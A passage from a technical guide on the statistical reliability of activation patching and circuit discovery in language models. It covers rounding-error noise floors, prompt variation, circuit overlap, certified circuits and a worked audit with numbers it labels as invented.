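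The batch size, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs can change the order in which numbers are added. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of these settings, always selecting the most probable token. Across the combinations, the standard deviation of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a maths competition was 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit precision. The competition has 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was about 1 point.

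Later layers can enlarge a rounding error, just as they can enlarge the difference a patch introduces. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) gives a theory in which rounding adds an error at each layer and the layer's Jacobian determines how much of the earlier error passes through. Multiplying the layers' largest gains can greatly overstate the total amplification, as it can for reconstruction errors.

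Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B by adding tiny differences to the input embeddings, mostly in 32-bit precision. They describe three regimes:

- The smallest differences disappear in rounding, and the final state stays exactly the same.
- Slightly larger ones survive, but rounding errors dominate the result. In Llama, a difference of length $10^{-10}$ grew by a similar factor whatever its direction.
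- Much larger ones behave more as the Jacobian predicts. At a length of 0.1, directions with larger singular values grew more.

In the second regime, Islam and colleagues report gains above a million. These gains can be misleading, because dividing a rounding error of 0.0001 by an inserted difference of $10^{-10}$ gives a million even if the network never amplifies any difference that much. In their sweeps of tiny differences, the maximum movement of the final state was between 0.0001 and 0.015. Such movements matter most when two answers are nearly tied. At an artificial near-tie, with input changes of up to $10^{-8}$, the preferred token differed in about 16 percent of pairs of neighbouring test points. Counting flipped answers is therefore more vulnerable to rounding than measuring the logit difference, especially in long generated texts, where one flipped token changes everything after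 it.

A researcher can measure the noise floor, the smallest effect that stands out from rounding error, as follows:

1. Run about 100 prompts without a patch, using the experiment's precision but several batch sizes.
2. For each prompt, record how far the readout moves between runs. The 95th percentile of these differences is a reasonable floor for a patch's effect on one prompt.
3. Repeat some of the patches in 32-bit precision, including the weakest ones that matter to the conclusion. If their effects change by more than the floor, run the whole experiment in 32-bit precision.

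The third step is necessary because a patch changes the numbers that later layers round, even if the batches are identical. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, running the same prompt in different batches changed the next token's probability by a median of 0.003, but by more than 0.04 for a tenth of the 250 prompts and by 0.18 in the worst case. An effect of 0.03 on one prompt could therefore easily be rounding error. An average effect of 0.03 over 100 prompts would be much less likely to be rounding error, because averaging 100 independent errors reduces their typical size tenfold.

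### Variation across prompts

The layer with the largest effect often changes when a researcher repeats the experiment. Tai repeatedly split the problems into two halves and found the best layer in each. Depending on the model and task, the best layers matched in 0 to 52 percent of splits. A broader range of layers was more stable. In the Llama task with wrong examples, the best layers never matched, but the layers selected on one half still restored 45 percentage points more answers on the second half than the other layers did.

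Choosing the best layer on a set of prompts also exaggerates its effect, because the choice favours layers that happened to do well on those prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the best layer for the puzzle task restored 60 percent of 30 answers. When Tai fixed the layer and tested 100 problems, patching restored 47 percent. The gap could be due to chance. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and measuring its effect on another.

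*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how much exact patch effects vary between prompts in GPT-2 small. For a typical connection between two components, the standard deviation was about half the mean. Gradient estimates were more variable, and their standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Researchers can still measure average effects despite this variation. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error over 100 prompts is only 5 percent of the mean. It is harder to use these averages to identify a circuit, the set of connections considered responsible for a behaviour, because a small change in an average can move a connection across the cut-off for inclusion.

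Méloux and colleagues measured how much the circuits change using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 between circuits from resampled versions of one dataset, 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrases. Resampling draws prompts with replacement, so each version contains only about 63 percent of the distinct prompts. This may be one reason it gave the least stable circuits.

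They suggest reporting the average overlap from at least 100 resamples, and tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

### Variation across settings

Changing the method can alter a circuit even more than changing the prompts. In an instruction-tuned Llama model, some combinations of settings produced circuits that overlapped by only 0.07 to 0.09 with the most typical circuit for the task. The smallest overlap came from the name task, where every circuit disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. Much of that instability may therefore come from circuits that failed to reproduce the model's behavior. Méloux and colleagues also found that changing the strength of the noise used to corrupt the input changed the circuit, so they recommend testing several strengths.

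Working circuits can also differ from one another. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) took five Pythia models and extracted 75 circuits that copy a token from earlier in a sequence. They grouped the tokens by how common they were and extracted three circuits per group in each model. Circuits from the same group overlapped by only 0.39 to 0.80 on average, depending on the model. Circuits from different groups overlapped only slightly less.

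But circuits from one group generally worked well on the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Of the connections that appeared in every group, 57 to 82 percent also appeared in all three extractions, compared with 1 to 2 percent of those found in only one group. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method selects one of many sets of connections that can perform the same computation. Their tests also detected a real difference in small transformers trained to use two distinct rules, where the circuits differed in both structure and function.

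Low overlap between two circuits does not prove that the model uses different mechanisms. A researcher should test each circuit on the prompts used to find the other, and can keep only the connections found in most repeats.

The score used to choose between circuits can also mislead. Researchers usually test a circuit by replacing the signals outside it, which changes the inputs to the components they keep. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits from four discovery methods. In 13 to 24 percent of pairs, the circuit that better matched the full model's output probabilities gave the same answer as the model less often on new prompts. Some disagreement between the two measures is unsurprising, because a small shift in probability can flip an answer while a larger one leaves it unchanged. But restoring some of the original signals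 reversed the wrong preference in 96 of 100 selected cases, which suggests the replaced signals contributed to it.

The type of replacement also mattered. Geng and colleagues edited a known circuit for completing a year and compared pairs of edited circuits. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 4.4 percent of pairs when the replacements came from other prompts, and in 53.4 percent when they were zeros.

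### What provable stability covers

Repeated runs can only sample the possible changes to a dataset. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, prove a guarantee for every change up to a certain size. Their method runs an existing discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the prompts, leaving out each prompt with probability $p$. It includes a component or connection if more than a share $\tau$ of the subsets select it, excludes it if more than that share reject it, and otherwise abstains. The number of prompts that someone could add, remove or replace is

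$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In the vision experiments, $p$ was 0.6 and $\tau$ was 0.95, which gives $r = 1$. The reason is that removing or replacing one prompt affects only the 40 percent of subsets that contain it. A component selected in more than 95 percent of subsets must therefore keep more than 55 percent.

Anani and colleagues describe this as an unchanged decision, with 99.9 percent confidence. But the argument guarantees only that most subsets would still select the component. The share of subsets that select it could fall below 95 percent after the edit, and the method would then abstain.

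A larger $r$ requires smaller subsets. The highest reported value, 59, requires leaving out about 99 percent of the prompts each time, so it is practical only for large datasets. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuit for the name task used 13 percent of the connections, compared with 30 percent for the ordinary method, and both circuits completed every test sentence correctly. Reusing saved computations kept the total computation to about 2.4 times that of a single run. The guarantee covers changes to the prompts, but not to the model or the discovery method. In the language experiments, that method used gradient estimates, so a connection could be stable because the estimate was consistently wrong.

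*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents a method for finding circuits with provable guarantees. Its main algorithm starts from the full network and removes a component only if a verification program proves that the remaining circuit still meets the chosen guarantee. One guarantee covers small changes to the input and requires the circuit's output to stay within a set distance of the full model's output for every input in a continuous region. The other requires the same closeness when the components outside the circuit are set to any values they could take on inputs in a region, so later layers cannot amplify an untested change in those values into a large error.

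In tests by Hadad and colleagues on four image datasets, only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of circuits found by testing sample inputs met the input guarantee. All the verified circuits met it by construction. Finding a verified circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling. The image models were small, and current verification tools cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

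### A worked audit

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher studies 200 pairs of prompts about landmarks in a 24-layer model, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. The logit difference between the clean prompt's city and the other city averages 4 in the clean runs and −4 in the corrupted runs, so the gap is 8. The researcher restores the clean MLP output at the last subject token, one layer at a time. On the first 100 pairs, the effect peaks at layer 6, with a smaller peak at layer 14. The other 100 pairs give these results:

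| Patch | Average effect, in logits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| Layer 14 | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
| Layer 6, random difference of equal length | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| Layer 6, unrelated landmark, equal length | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Layer 6, shrunk to match layer 14 | 0.7 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Layer 6, reworded prompts | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.8 |

The intervals come from resampling whole prompt pairs. If the researcher had tested several random patches per pair, treating each patch as a separate data point would have made the intervals too narrow.

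The patching code passes two checks. Writing a run's activations back into the same run changes nothing, and replacing all of a layer's activations with those from the other run gives a recovery score of 1 at every layer. Rounding differences from changing the batch size shift a prompt's logit difference by less than 0.06 in 95 percent of cases. The average effects of the real patches are much larger than this.

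**Gain.** The difference made by the layer 6 patch has length 4. It grows to 8 by the output of layer 14 and to 24 by the last layer, an absolute gain of 6. The difference made by the layer 14 patch grows from 3 to 9 by the last layer, an absolute gain of 3. The state itself becomes 5 times as long after layer 6 and 2.5 times as long after layer 14. Dividing each absolute gain by the state's growth gives a relative gain of 1.2 for both patches.

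**Rescaling.** The researcher compares the two sites at the same depth by shrinking the layer 6 difference to three eighths of its length, so that it has length 3 when it leaves layer 14. Its effect falls to 0.7, below the 1.2 for layer 14. The higher score at layer 6 therefore depends on a longer patch and on growth in the layers between the two sites. The shrunken patch has almost three eighths of the original effect, so the response is close to linear over this range. A full scaling test would show whether it stays linear at other patch lengths.

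The random patch has almost no effect, but a patch from an unrelated landmark, such as the Great Wall of China, still has an effect of 0.8. Both the unrelated and the matching source lower the logit of the corrupted prompt's city by 0.8, because they remove the old landmark. Only the matching source also raises the logit of the right city, by 1.2. So 60 percent of the original effect of 2.0 depends on which landmark is in the source prompt.

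**Joint patch.** Restoring both MLP outputs has an effect of 2.4, less than 3.2, the sum of their separate effects. If the layer 14 MLP is held at its corrupted output, the effect of patching layer 6 falls from 2.0 to 1.3. The other 0.7 must have passed through the layer 14 MLP. Restoring that MLP as well adds 1.1, almost the same as the 1.2 it adds on its own. The transport contrast is therefore only −0.1, and the two outputs combine almost additively.

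When the researcher resamples the first 100 pairs, the peak falls in layers 5 to 7 in 98 percent of resamples, but at layer 6 in only 51 percent. In the reverse experiment, inserting the corrupted layer 6 output into the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.6, so other parts of the network can supply most of what layer 6 contributes.

The evidence supports the claim that restoring the layer 6 MLP output on these landmark prompts recovers about a quarter of the gap between the runs, and that more than half of this effect depends on the landmark in the source prompt. It also shows that part of the effect passes through the layer 14 MLP. It does not show that layer 6 holds more information about the city than layer 14, or that the model needs the layer 6 MLP to answer.

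### What to report

- The model, numerical precision, batch size and noise floor.
- The prompts, any exclusions, and which prompts the researcher used to choose the site.
- The results of writing activations back into their own run and of the full swap.
- The effect in logits as well as the recovery score, with the logit of each answer.
- The length of the patch difference and its absolute and relative gain.
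- The effects of random and unrelated patches of the same length.
- Intervals from resampling prompts, and how often the peak moved.
- Every setting tested, including those that gave a different result.
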